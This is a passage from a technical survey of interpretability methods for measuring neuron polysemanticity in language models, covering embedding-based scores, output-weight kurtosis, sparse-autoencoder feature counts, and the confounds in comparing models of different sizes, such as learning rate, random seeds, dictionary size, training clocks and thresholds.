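Another approach uses vector similarity instead of a judge. An embedding model turns each image or passage into a vector, and similar content gets vectors that point in similar directions. If a neuron's top examples have similar vectors, they probably share a theme.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, define two such scores for vision models. They crop each top image to the part that matters for the neuron and embed it with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. With vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, a neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

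$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For the polysemanticity score, a clustering program divides the examples into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and the score compares the groups' overall directions:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{i \in A} v_i,\ \sum_{i \in B} v_i\Big)$$

Clarity and polysemanticity measure different things, so low clarity doesn't by itself show that a neuron is polysemantic. Suppose a neuron's 20 top examples are ten identical pictures of cats and ten identical pictures of cars, and the cat vectors are at right angles to the car vectors. Of the 380 ordered pairs, 180 have similarity 1 and the rest have similarity 0, so clarity is 0.47. The similarity between the two groups is 0, so polysemanticity is 1. A neuron with one vague theme, where every pair of examples has similarity 0.47, also has a clarity of 0.47. But any split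 of its examples into two groups of ten gives groups with similarity 0.9, so its polysemanticity is only 0.1.

The clustering program always returns two groups, even when there is only one theme. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) accounts for this by calibrating its scores against what chance would produce. Its index multiplies three parts: how well the top examples separate into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how different the clusters' meanings are according to CLIP. A neuron gets a high index only if it does reasonably well on all three.

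Similar measures exist for language models. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) embeds the text examples that most activate a neuron, then computes the distances between the embeddings and counts the clusters they form. *TopK Language Models* (2025) takes the tokens on which a neuron's average activation is high and measures how much the similarities between those tokens' embeddings vary.

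All these scores depend on how the embedding model represents similarity, which may not match how the network does. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a boarfish, a kind of fish. The stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them quite differently. Most of these methods also embed only the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so a feature that activates it more weakly won't affect the score.

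### Kurtosis of output weights

A neuron's output weights offer evidence that doesn't depend on any sample of text. Each token $v$ has a vector $u_v$, called its unembedding vector, that the model uses to compute the token's score at the output. If the neuron's output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ point in a similar direction to $u_v$, activating the neuron makes that token more likely. Dravid and colleagues compute the cosine similarity for all $V$ tokens and then the excess kurtosis of the resulting list:

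$$s_v = \cos(w_{\text{out}}, u_v), \qquad K = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the similarities and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Because of the fourth power, $K$ is large when a few tokens have similarities far from the mean. Subtracting 3 makes $K$ zero for a normal distribution, which is roughly what random weights give.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and a neuron has similarity 0.5 with one of them and 0 with the others. The mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation about 0.05, which puts the one token 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. Therefore $K \approx 9.95^4/100 - 3 \approx 95$. The same calculation for neurons that promote more tokens equally gives:

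| Tokens promoted, out of 100 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 |
| 50 | −2.0 |

Kurtosis measures how concentrated a neuron's effect on the vocabulary is, which is not quite the same as whether the neuron has one meaning. The formula doesn't use the tokens' meanings, so a neuron that promotes two unrelated words scores 45, while one that promotes ten words for dogs scores about 5.

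Some evidence links high kurtosis to neurons that represent specific concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier research had linked to specific concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. But those concept neurons also have coherent lists of promoted tokens, so this isn't a fully independent test. The evidence would be more convincing if kurtosis also predicted which neurons respond to a single kind of input. Avrahamy and colleagues also found that kurtosis is near zero before training, so high values reflect something the model has learned.

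Neurons that act through later layers are another problem. A neuron in an early layer may represent one feature cleanly and pass it on to other neurons without directly promoting any particular token. A neuron's direct effect can also be broad. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons make most capitalized tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely, so their function is simple but their kurtosis is probably low.

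The range of possible kurtosis values also depends on the size of the vocabulary. A neuron that promotes exactly one token scores about 95 with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly 50,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000. Avrahamy and colleagues calculate kurtosis from dot products instead of cosines, which makes it sensitive to the length of the token vectors. They had to exclude "glitch tokens" from their method for splitting up neurons, because the model had rarely seen these tokens in training and their vectors have extreme lengths.

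*Learning from Emergence* (2023) uses a related score, which measures how far a neuron's activation on an input deviates from its average, on the assumption that a monosemantic neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) averages this score over inputs that share a feature and treats the highest-scoring feature as the one the neuron represents. But a neuron that fires strongly on three unrelated rare features shows the same pattern, so a high score doesn't rule out polysemanticity.

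### Counting dictionary features

If a sparse autoencoder has found a layer's features, one can count how many of them involve a given neuron. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, did this for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using existing SAEs with 32,768 dictionary entries each. If $c_{ij}$ is the weight that connects entry $i$ to neuron $j$, the neuron's polysemanticity is the number of weights above a threshold:

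$$P_j = \#\{\, i : c_{ij} > 0.2 \,\}$$

Some neurons had more than 500 such entries.

The number of dictionary entries that connect to a neuron depends heavily on the dictionary size and weight threshold the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary has more entries that could connect to a neuron, so the count can rise without any change in the model. If each entry's direction has length one and the threshold is 0.2, an entry can count toward at most 24 neurons. An entry spread evenly over 2,048 neurons has a weight of about 0.022 on each, so it counts toward none of them.

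The entries may also differ in how specific they are. Gong and colleagues point out that a dictionary might split a neuron for dogs into entries for separate breeds, but split a neuron for cats and cars into just one entry for cats and one for cars. A simple count would then make the dog neuron look more polysemantic. To reduce this problem, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each entry, embedded the descriptions, and grouped entries with similar meanings. They tried four similarity cutoffs, from 0.40 down to 0.15, because no single cutoff is obviously correct.

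Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron into components without using a dictionary. Their method rotates the neuron's weight vector slightly to raise the kurtosis, sets aside the tokens responsible, and repeats. When they removed one component from a neuron's input weights, the neuron's activation fell almost to zero on inputs that matched that component and hardly changed on others, so the components seem to correspond to real parts of the neuron's behavior. But the method runs for 50 rounds on every neuron, so it doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

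### The granularity problem

Under every measure, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how finely concepts are divided. The dog breeds are one example of this problem, and the earlier neuron for cats and dogs is another.

A probe's F1 score alone does not show whether a neuron represents a broader concept or mixes unrelated ones. Suppose a neuron fires on all 100 cat passages and all 100 dog passages in a dataset with no other mammals, and on nothing else. For the label "mammal", F1 is 1. For "cat", recall is still 1 but precision is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. A neuron that fires on the cat passages and 100 passages about tax law would also score 0.67 for "cat". Somebody has to look at the false positives to tell the two neurons apart.

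Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that fires on all passive verbs but has low precision because it also fires on neighboring prepositions and some past participles. It seems to represent a somewhat broader grammatical category than its label. Another neuron in the same model fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones, so it has high precision and low recall for "verb". Neither neuron seems to mix unrelated things, though their categories differ from the standard grammatical ones.

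A model's neurons can also be more specific than the probe's label. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model might have separate neurons for different reasons a word is in capitals, such as abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then do worse than in a model with a single neuron for capitals, even though the separate neurons are no more polysemantic.

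Each measure distinguishes features at a particular level of detail. In probing, the labels set that level. When a judge reviews a neuron's top-activating examples, it depends on the judge's instructions and sense of which examples belong together. For embedding scores, it depends on the embedding model, and for dictionary counts, on the dictionary size and any later grouping.

Whether the inputs that activate a neuron are unrelated is partly a human judgment, because the distinctions a network makes don't always settle the question. If no part of a network distinguishes cats from dogs, it makes sense to say that it has one concept for both. But by the same rule, the single neuron in the *Towards Monosemanticity* example, which fires on two of four unrelated text types, would count as monosemantic, because that model can't tell the two types apart. Researchers can apply the same level of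 detail to every neuron they compare, and check whether their conclusion holds at other levels.

### Words with several meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may just be responding to the word, even though it may seem to combine finance and geography. In April 2026, Ait Hou and Hwa tested how much of the apparent overlap between concepts comes from shared words.

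They used sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word, and selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings. They then compared the MLP activations at the target word in four kinds of sentence pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (loans) twice | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

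In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word used in two senses produced more similar activations than synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. If neurons mainly represented meaning, synonyms would have the higher similarity.

To compare layers and models, they divide this gap by the full range of similarities:

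$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

Here $M$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair. A positive $R_{\text{lex}}$ means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the effect weakens but doesn't disappear.

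This is partly expected because a model starts from a vector for each token, which is the same whatever the token means in context. Those starting vectors alone give GPT-2 an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.71. The first MLP layer scores only slightly higher, and all later layers score lower. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect isn't merely inherited from the starting vectors, but these figures only weakly support that. The effect's origin doesn't matter much for measuring polysemanticity, since a neuron that detects a word can look like a mixture of concepts either way.

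They also applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. For the neurons that these scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. This figure counts pairs of inputs, not neurons, and covers only inputs with ambiguous words, so it doesn't show how many supposedly polysemantic neurons are really word detectors. When they corrected the scores for GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and an average of 10.4% across layers. They consider this a lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 clearest detectors of each word.

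The problem remains with sparse autoencoders. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the active dictionary entries in GPT-2 responded about equally to both senses of a word, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same percentages. Such an entry may still be monosemantic in that it represents a single word, but a researcher who assumes that each entry stands for one concept will get the wrong count.

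A simple precaution is to check whether a neuron's top examples share a word. If they do, the researcher can test whether the neuron responds differently to the word's different senses.

### The measures compared

In this table, "inputs" means what activates a neuron and "outputs" means the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. The last column does not cover the ways model size itself can distort a comparison.

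| Measure | Inputs or outputs? | Needs labels? | Can scores be compared across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged top examples | Inputs | No | Yes, with the same data, judge and instructions |
| Explanation score | Inputs | No | Yes, with the same data, explaining model and simulator |
| Sparse probing | Inputs | Yes | Yes, with the same labelled data, but models may divide up the feature differently |
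| Spread of embedded examples | Inputs | No, though Gupta and Kumar's index uses them | Yes, with the same data and embedding model |
| Kurtosis of output weights | Outputs | No | Mainly between models with the same vocabulary |
| Count of dictionary features | Inputs, through the activations used to train the dictionary | No | Only with great care, because the count depends on dictionary size, threshold and grouping |

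## What must be held equal when models of different sizes are compared

Even if a researcher scores a small and a large model with the same data, judge and instructions and finds fewer polysemantic neurons in the large one, size may not be the cause. The two models also differ in how much they trained relative to their size, in their learning rates and random seeds, and in how many neurons the researcher had to choose from. Any of these differences can create an apparent effect of size or hide a real one.

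### Measures of size

Pythia models are named for their total parameter counts. In the 70M model, almost three quarters of the parameters are in the embedding tables, which hold vectors for every token in the vocabulary. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the count, which raises the size ratio between the 12B and 70M models from about 170 to about 600.

Other measures of size give very different ratios for the same two models:

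| Measure | 160M | 12B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 85 million | 11.3 billion | 133 |
| Total parameters | 160 million | 12 billion | 75 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 737,280 | 20 |
| Width | 768 | 5,120 | 6.7 |
| Layers | 12 | 36 | 3 |

Suppose the small model has 1,000 monosemantic neurons and the large one has 20,000. They make up the same share of all neurons in both models, but the large model has almost three quarters fewer of them per parameter.

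Theories about features competing for room are about width, so the most relevant comparison changes the width and keeps the number of layers the same. Pythia has two such pairs. The width doubles between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have 24 layers each, and rises by 60% between the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which have 32 each. However, the learning rates also differ within each pair.

Researchers also have to decide which layers to compare. Layer 6 is halfway through Pythia-160M but only a sixth of the way through Pythia-12B, so researchers usually match layers by relative depth. For example, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M with layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B.

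Differences between layers of one model can be larger than any plausible effect of size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with different random seeds. In layer 4, 22% of the dictionary entries almost never reappeared in another run, compared with 3% in layer 10.

Matching layers by relative depth is a convention, though. If joining word pieces into words takes two layers in any model, then layer 2 of a small model corresponds to layer 2 of a large one. Comparing the models at several depths would show whether the conclusion depends on how the layers are matched.

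### Tokens per parameter

Pythia's 300 billion training tokens come to about 1,900 per parameter for the 160M model and 25 for the 12B model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper estimated that training uses computing power most efficiently at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that estimate, the 12B model trained on close to the most efficient number of tokens for its size, while the 160M model trained on more than 90 times the most efficient number for its own.

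Such long training can make a small model worse. *PolyPythias* reports that benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the models below 410M parameters, most in the smallest. The likely cause is saturation, a late decline that earlier research links to small models having too few dimensions for their large vocabularies. Comparing final checkpoints may therefore mean comparing a small model whose performance has declined with a large one that is still improving.

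Long training could also favor the small model. The largest toy networks in Jermyn and colleagues' study seemed to keep gaining monosemantic neurons after their loss had levelled off. If language models do the same, the 160M model had far more opportunity to gain them than the 12B model.

A researcher could instead compare the two models at 25 tokens per parameter, which the 160M model reaches after 4 billion tokens, around step 1,900. But the small model has then seen much less text. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens has appeared about 400 times by then, compared with 30,000 times in the full run. Models of different sizes can't be matched on both the amount of text and the tokens per parameter, so a careful study would report both comparisons and check whether they agree.

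### Learning rate and batch size

The 160M model was trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and the 12B model with 0.00012. Using the same rate for both would not have made the comparison fairer, because the effect of a learning rate depends on width.

Pythia's learning rates compensate only roughly for differences in model width. Pythia used Adam, a training algorithm that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A neuron adds up one weighted input for every dimension of the residual stream. If every input has size 1 and every weight moves in the direction that raises the sum, one step changes the sum by the width times the learning rate. In the 160M model, that is $768 \times 0.0006 \approx 0.46$. The same learning rate would give $5{,}120 \times 0.0006 \approx 3.1$ in the 12B model, but that model used a lower rate, which gives 0.61. The 410M and 1B models have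 the same learning rate as each other, and their sums change by 0.31 and 0.61.

Maximal update parametrization (muP) scales the starting weights and learning rate of each type of layer with width, so that a training step changes the activations by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks. For the large weight matrices inside the network, it divides Adam's learning rate by the width. A rate tuned on a narrow model then works well on a wide one too. In its basic form, muP doesn't correct for differences in depth, batch size or amount of data.

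Pythia's batch size is the same for every model, but it is four to eight times what developers normally use for models under a billion parameters. With a batch a quarter as large, the 160M model would have taken 4,000 steps instead of 1,000 over its first 2.1 billion tokens, and its features might have formed after less text.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how much a learning rate alone can change the timing of feature formation. They trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same data, varying only the learning rate of the readout, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for each token. Each fourfold increase in that rate made the median feature of the readout's weights peak one checkpoint earlier, moving the peak from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss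 was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest's (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). By the end of training, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

Models that end up almost equally good can develop quite differently early in training. The size of this effect may not carry over to larger models, because each setting was run only once and the readout held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

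### Random seeds

*PolyPythias* provides ten training runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data.

Most runs of a given size reached similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Between runs of the same size, kappa was about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by around step 10,000. The researchers suspect the early agreement was higher because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

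Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Someone who had only one of these two runs could have concluded that models stop improving with size somewhere between 160M and 410M.

The timing of training phases can vary even more. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each run into five phases, based on properties of the weights such as their average size and variance. The 160M model left the first phase at step 2,000 in every run. The 410M runs left it at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps even without the two outliers. One run at each size therefore couldn't have shown whether the larger model tends to leave the first phase later. The smaller models show no steady trend either, averaging 5,000 steps at 14M, 7,000 at 31M and 6,000 at 70M. The phases may not correspond exactly between sizes, because the researchers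 fitted a separate statistical model to each size.

The team also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and tracked their scores through training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. This doesn't show that the timing is the same, because curves that all rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later.

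The extra runs stop at 410M, so they don't show how much a 12B model would vary. Assuming it would vary little is risky because the largest of the five sizes was the least consistent.

### Matching the dictionaries

A study that uses sparse autoencoders also has to match dictionary size, and it could give both models the same number of dictionary entries or the same multiple of their width. A dictionary of 32,768 entries is about 43 times the width of Pythia-160M but only 8 times the width of Pythia-6.9B.

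If dictionary size is a fixed multiple of model width, the number of entries grows in proportion to width regardless of what the model has learned. With 64 entries per unit of width, the 12B model gets 6.7 times as many entries as the 160M model. Using the same number of entries for every model can hide a real difference in how many features the models have. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that in the simplest case, where every feature is either present or absent, the best dictionary of $N$ entries represents the $N$ most frequent features. In that case, a dictionary of 16,384 entries would represent 16,384 features whether the model has 20,000 or 200,000.

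The number of entries can also greatly exceed the number of features they represent. Some features are manifolds, meaning that their values lie along a curve or surface. The direction of a circle, for instance, can take any angle. A dictionary can lower its loss by covering the circle with dozens of entries, each for a narrow range of angles, while it leaves out rarer features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the $i$th feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ entries falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features found is

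$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, 100 million entries found 3 million features. We don't know whether real dictionaries scale this poorly, because that depends on the shapes of real features. In tests on some artificial shapes, the autoencoders stopped adding entries early.

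Larger dictionaries also tend to split features, for example by replacing one entry for dogs with entries for several breeds. This can affect when features appear to form as well as how many are counted. If a model recognizes dogs by step 1,000 but spaniels only by step 20,000, its features will appear to form later when measured with the larger dictionary.

Two dictionaries of the same size can differ even when they are trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed. They paired up the entries of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as the same feature if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the entries matched for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

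Dictionary size, rather than model size, may explain why Llama's features were less reproducible than Pythia's. The Llama dictionary had 131,000 entries and the Pythia one 32,768, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less even on the same model. The two models also come from different families, which is another possible explanation.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues show how much the matching rule can matter. They called an entry unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. These are their figures for layers near the middle of two models:

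| Dictionary entries | Unstable in Pythia-160M | Unstable in Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| 32,768 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| 65,536 | 46.8% | 2.4% |

When both dictionaries have 65,536 entries, the share of unstable entries is almost 20 times as high in Pythia, the smaller model, as in Gemma. But Gemma is three times as wide, so roughly matching dictionary size relative to width would mean comparing Gemma's largest dictionary with Pythia's smallest, which reduces the ratio to 2.6. The 46.8% figure is an outlier among the results, but a researcher who had tried only that dictionary size couldn't have known this.

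Sparsity and training time matter too. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of entries that could be active at once from 32 to 80. This increased the variation in activations that the dictionary accounted for from 86% to 90%, but it also raised the share of unstable entries from 5.3% to 11.8%. If a larger model needs more active entries to reach the same reconstruction quality, a study can match sparsity or reconstruction quality, but not both. Longer training made the dictionaries more stable, though about 8% of entries were unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

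These results make it hard to interpret a missing feature. If a dictionary for the large model has an entry for chess openings and one for the small model doesn't, the small model may lack the feature, or its dictionary may have missed it. A probe trained directly on the small model's activations can help tell which. Researchers can also train several dictionaries for each model and compare only the entries that recur. In GPT-2, the recurring entries contributed most of what the model needed for its predictions. The entries that didn't recur weren't simply noise, because as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, although each run divided that space differently.

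### Untrained networks as a control

Models with random weights provide a useful baseline because they have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In every case, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 entries from the autoencoder's dictionary. To score an explanation, it judged whether the tokens marked in a text were those on which the entry was active.

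The scores rose with model size, but they also rose in the networks with random weights, where learning can't explain the increase. The researchers suspect that the dictionaries caused it. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the model had dimensions, so the 70M model's had 32,768 entries and the 6.9B model's had 262,144. Each entry in a larger dictionary can be more specific, which makes it easier to tell when that entry should be active.

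In the smaller models, the trained version scored clearly higher than the random one, but in the larger models the gap narrowed. A study that didn't also score random versions could therefore report a trend in the wrong direction. For example, if the trained models' score rose from 0.75 to 0.85 with size while the random versions' score rose from 0.60 to 0.82, the raw score would improve by 0.10, but the part that learning could account for would shrink from 0.15 to 0.03.

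Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues found that entries in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than those in early layers, while entries in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens even in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many entries recurred across seeds in a trained GPT-2, but very few did in a random one. A measure that separates trained from random networks at every size is better for comparing models of different sizes.

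### Choosing and explaining neurons

Some studies search for the neuron that best matches a given feature, as in sparse probing limited to one neuron. This favors larger models because they have more candidates. If each neuron had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the feature by chance alone, the 160M model, with 36,864 neurons, would have a 31% chance of producing at least one false match. The 12B model, with 737,280 neurons, would almost certainly produce at least one, and about seven on average.

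Testing the chosen neuron on new data removes most matches due to luck in the sample, but not the larger model's advantage of having more neurons to choose from. That advantage is a real consequence of size if the question is whether a model has any neuron for French. To compare how polysemantic a typical neuron is, the researcher should draw the same number of neurons at random from each model.

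A fixed explainer may put the larger model at a disadvantage. For example, a neuron in a small model might respond to French text, while one in a large model responds to arguments that concede a point before rejecting it. Both are monosemantic, but the explainer may describe the first well and the second badly. The large model's neurons would then get lower scores, and a researcher might take them for polysemantic. This probably wasn't the main effect in the study by Heap and colleagues, where scores rose with size. Researchers can check for it by rescoring some of the neurons with a stronger explainer and seeing whether the large model's scores rise more than the small one's.

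### Which clock to use

Studies of timing also need a way to measure how far training has progressed. Suppose a feature appears at step 1,000 in both the 160M and the 12B model. Processing one token during training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, so the compute used is about $6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$. The comparison then looks like this:

| Clock | 160M | 12B | Which model is earlier? |
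|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| Tokens | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | Neither |
| Share of the run | 0.7% | 0.7% | Neither |
| Compute, in operations | $2.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 160M, by a factor of 75 |
| Tokens per parameter | 13 | 0.17 | 12B, by a factor of 75 |

Loss can also be used to measure training progress. Suppose a small model and a large model both form a feature at step 1,000, when the loss is 4.2 in the small model and 3.8 in the large one. The large model reached a loss of 4.2 before it formed the feature, so measured by loss, the feature appears later in the large model.

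Models should be compared at equal token counts when the question is whether a larger model learns more from the same text, and at equal compute when the question is which model needs less compute to acquire a feature. Comparing them at equal loss helps to show whether the larger model is simply ahead in everything or has learned things in a different order. However, two models can have the same average loss while being good at different things.

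Steps and tokens are less useful for comparing models from different families. He and colleagues found that the readout changes most between steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia, and between steps 9,000 and 28,000 in OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The OLMo period starts and ends after more than 17 times as many steps as the Pythia period. As a share of training, the periods are much closer, at 0.4% to 1.1% for Pythia and 1% to 3% of the main training stage for OLMo. The OLMo result is weaker evidence because its peak wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

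### Thresholds and checkpoints

To date a feature, a researcher also has to decide how much of it counts as having it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, distinguish a fixed threshold, such as 80% accuracy, from a relative one, which is a share of the best performance the model ever reaches. The choice can reverse the answer. Here are two invented learning curves:

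| Step | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 18% |
| 4,000 | 30% | 42% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 16,000 | 40% | 80% |
| 143,000 | 40% | 90% |

With a fixed threshold of 40%, the large model has the skill at step 4,000 and the small one at step 16,000. If the threshold is instead half of each model's final value, it is 20% for the small model, which reaches it at step 2,000, and 45% for the large model, which reaches it at step 8,000.

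A relative threshold makes a weak model seem to learn a skill early because the model has so little left to learn. Liu and colleagues give this as a likely reason why skills appeared in a consistent order across models only with fixed thresholds. But a fixed threshold can leave a small model with no acquisition date for a skill. The small model in the table, for example, never reaches the 50% threshold. Leaving such cases out limits the comparison to skills that the small model learned.

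Saturation further complicates relative thresholds. If a small model peaks at 40% and then falls to 30%, a threshold set at half its best value is 20%, while one set at half its final value is 15%.

Some measurements show a feature's strength only relative to its own peak. A crosscoder has a separate decoder direction for each feature at each checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues rescaled these lengths so that every feature has a maximum of 1. Any threshold on the rescaled lengths is a fraction of the feature's own peak, so a feature that is always weak in the small model can appear to form as early as a strong one in the large model.

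It also matters whether a study measures activations or outputs. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state at step 512 whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verb forms, such as "is" and "are", was still at chance. If the delay between the internal feature and the correct output differs between model sizes, a study based on outputs will find a difference in timing even where the features formed at the same time. Measuring activations directly is safer for questions about features.

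Widely spaced checkpoints limit how precise any date can be. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens, or every 9,500 steps in Pythia. At that spacing, skills that appear at steps 1,000 and 9,000 would get the same date, while skills that appear a few steps apart on either side of a checkpoint would get dates 9,500 steps apart. This may be fine for ranking skills that appear far apart, but it can't show what happens early in training.

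Even Pythia's full set of checkpoints gives only a rough estimate of how far apart two models learn a feature. If the feature first passes the threshold at the step-512 checkpoint in one model and at the step-1,000 checkpoint in another, the real gap could be anything from 1 step to 743. Noise may also push a score above the threshold briefly. In their analysis of word categories, He and colleagues counted a category as learned only if its score stayed above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

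### What a sound comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether neurons become more or less polysemantic with size, a study would ideally use models that differ only in width. They would have the same data, batch size and number of layers, with learning rates adjusted for width and several seeds per size. The study would draw the same number of random neurons from each model, in layers at the same relative depth, and score them with the same measure at the same level of detail. It would then repeat this on untrained copies of each model. It would be worth comparing the models twice, once after the same number of training tokens and once after the same number of training tokens per parameter. A study that used dictionaries would need several dictionary sizes and seeds for each model.

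To compare when features form, researchers should train the models on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size and the same learning-rate schedule except for the adjustment for width. They should choose the features in advance, because dictionaries trained separately on each model may find different ones, and look for each feature in the activations at the same closely spaced checkpoints. They should report each feature's onset under both a fixed and a relative threshold, in both tokens and compute, along with the spread between seeds. A difference in onset smaller than that spread, or smaller than the gap between checkpoints, isn't evidence that size affects timing.

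## What neuron studies found as models grew, 2022 to 2025

Some neuron studies from these years found more specialized neurons in larger models, some found fewer, and one found no clear change. None of the studies met all the conditions for a sound comparison.

### Features that gain or lose a dedicated neuron

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, to detect more than 100 features in ten categories. For each model and feature, they took the layer where the probe did best, then averaged the F1 scores within each category.

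On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but the effect depended on the type of feature. Representations of programming languages and of facts about people, such as their occupation, became more concentrated as models grew. Those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations.

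The researchers suggest that two processes are involved. Larger models learn more of the rarer features, so a feature that had no dedicated neuron can gain one. A neuron for a broad feature can also split into several neurons for narrower ones, an idea they take from *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). Splitting lowers a probe's score even when every neuron is monosemantic, as in the earlier example of words in capitals. If one neuron for capitals becomes three, and each covers a third of the cases and never fires on anything else, the best single neuron's F1 drops from 1 to 0.5.

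Many individual features followed neither pattern and seemed to gain or lose a good neuron almost at random from one size to the next. Each size had only one training run, so these jumps may be chance. The gains for programming languages and facts may also be partly due to selection, since the 6.9B model has 43 times as many neurons to choose from as the 70M model.

Even the best neuron alone usually wasn't enough to detect a feature. Probes on the best single neuron had an average F1 of 0.83 across all models and features, compared with about 0.90 for eight well-chosen neurons and 0.57 for one random neuron.

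### Conflicting evidence from early layers

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers uses far more superposition than the rest. Much of their evidence comes from 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. They found many early neurons that distinguished a compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases.

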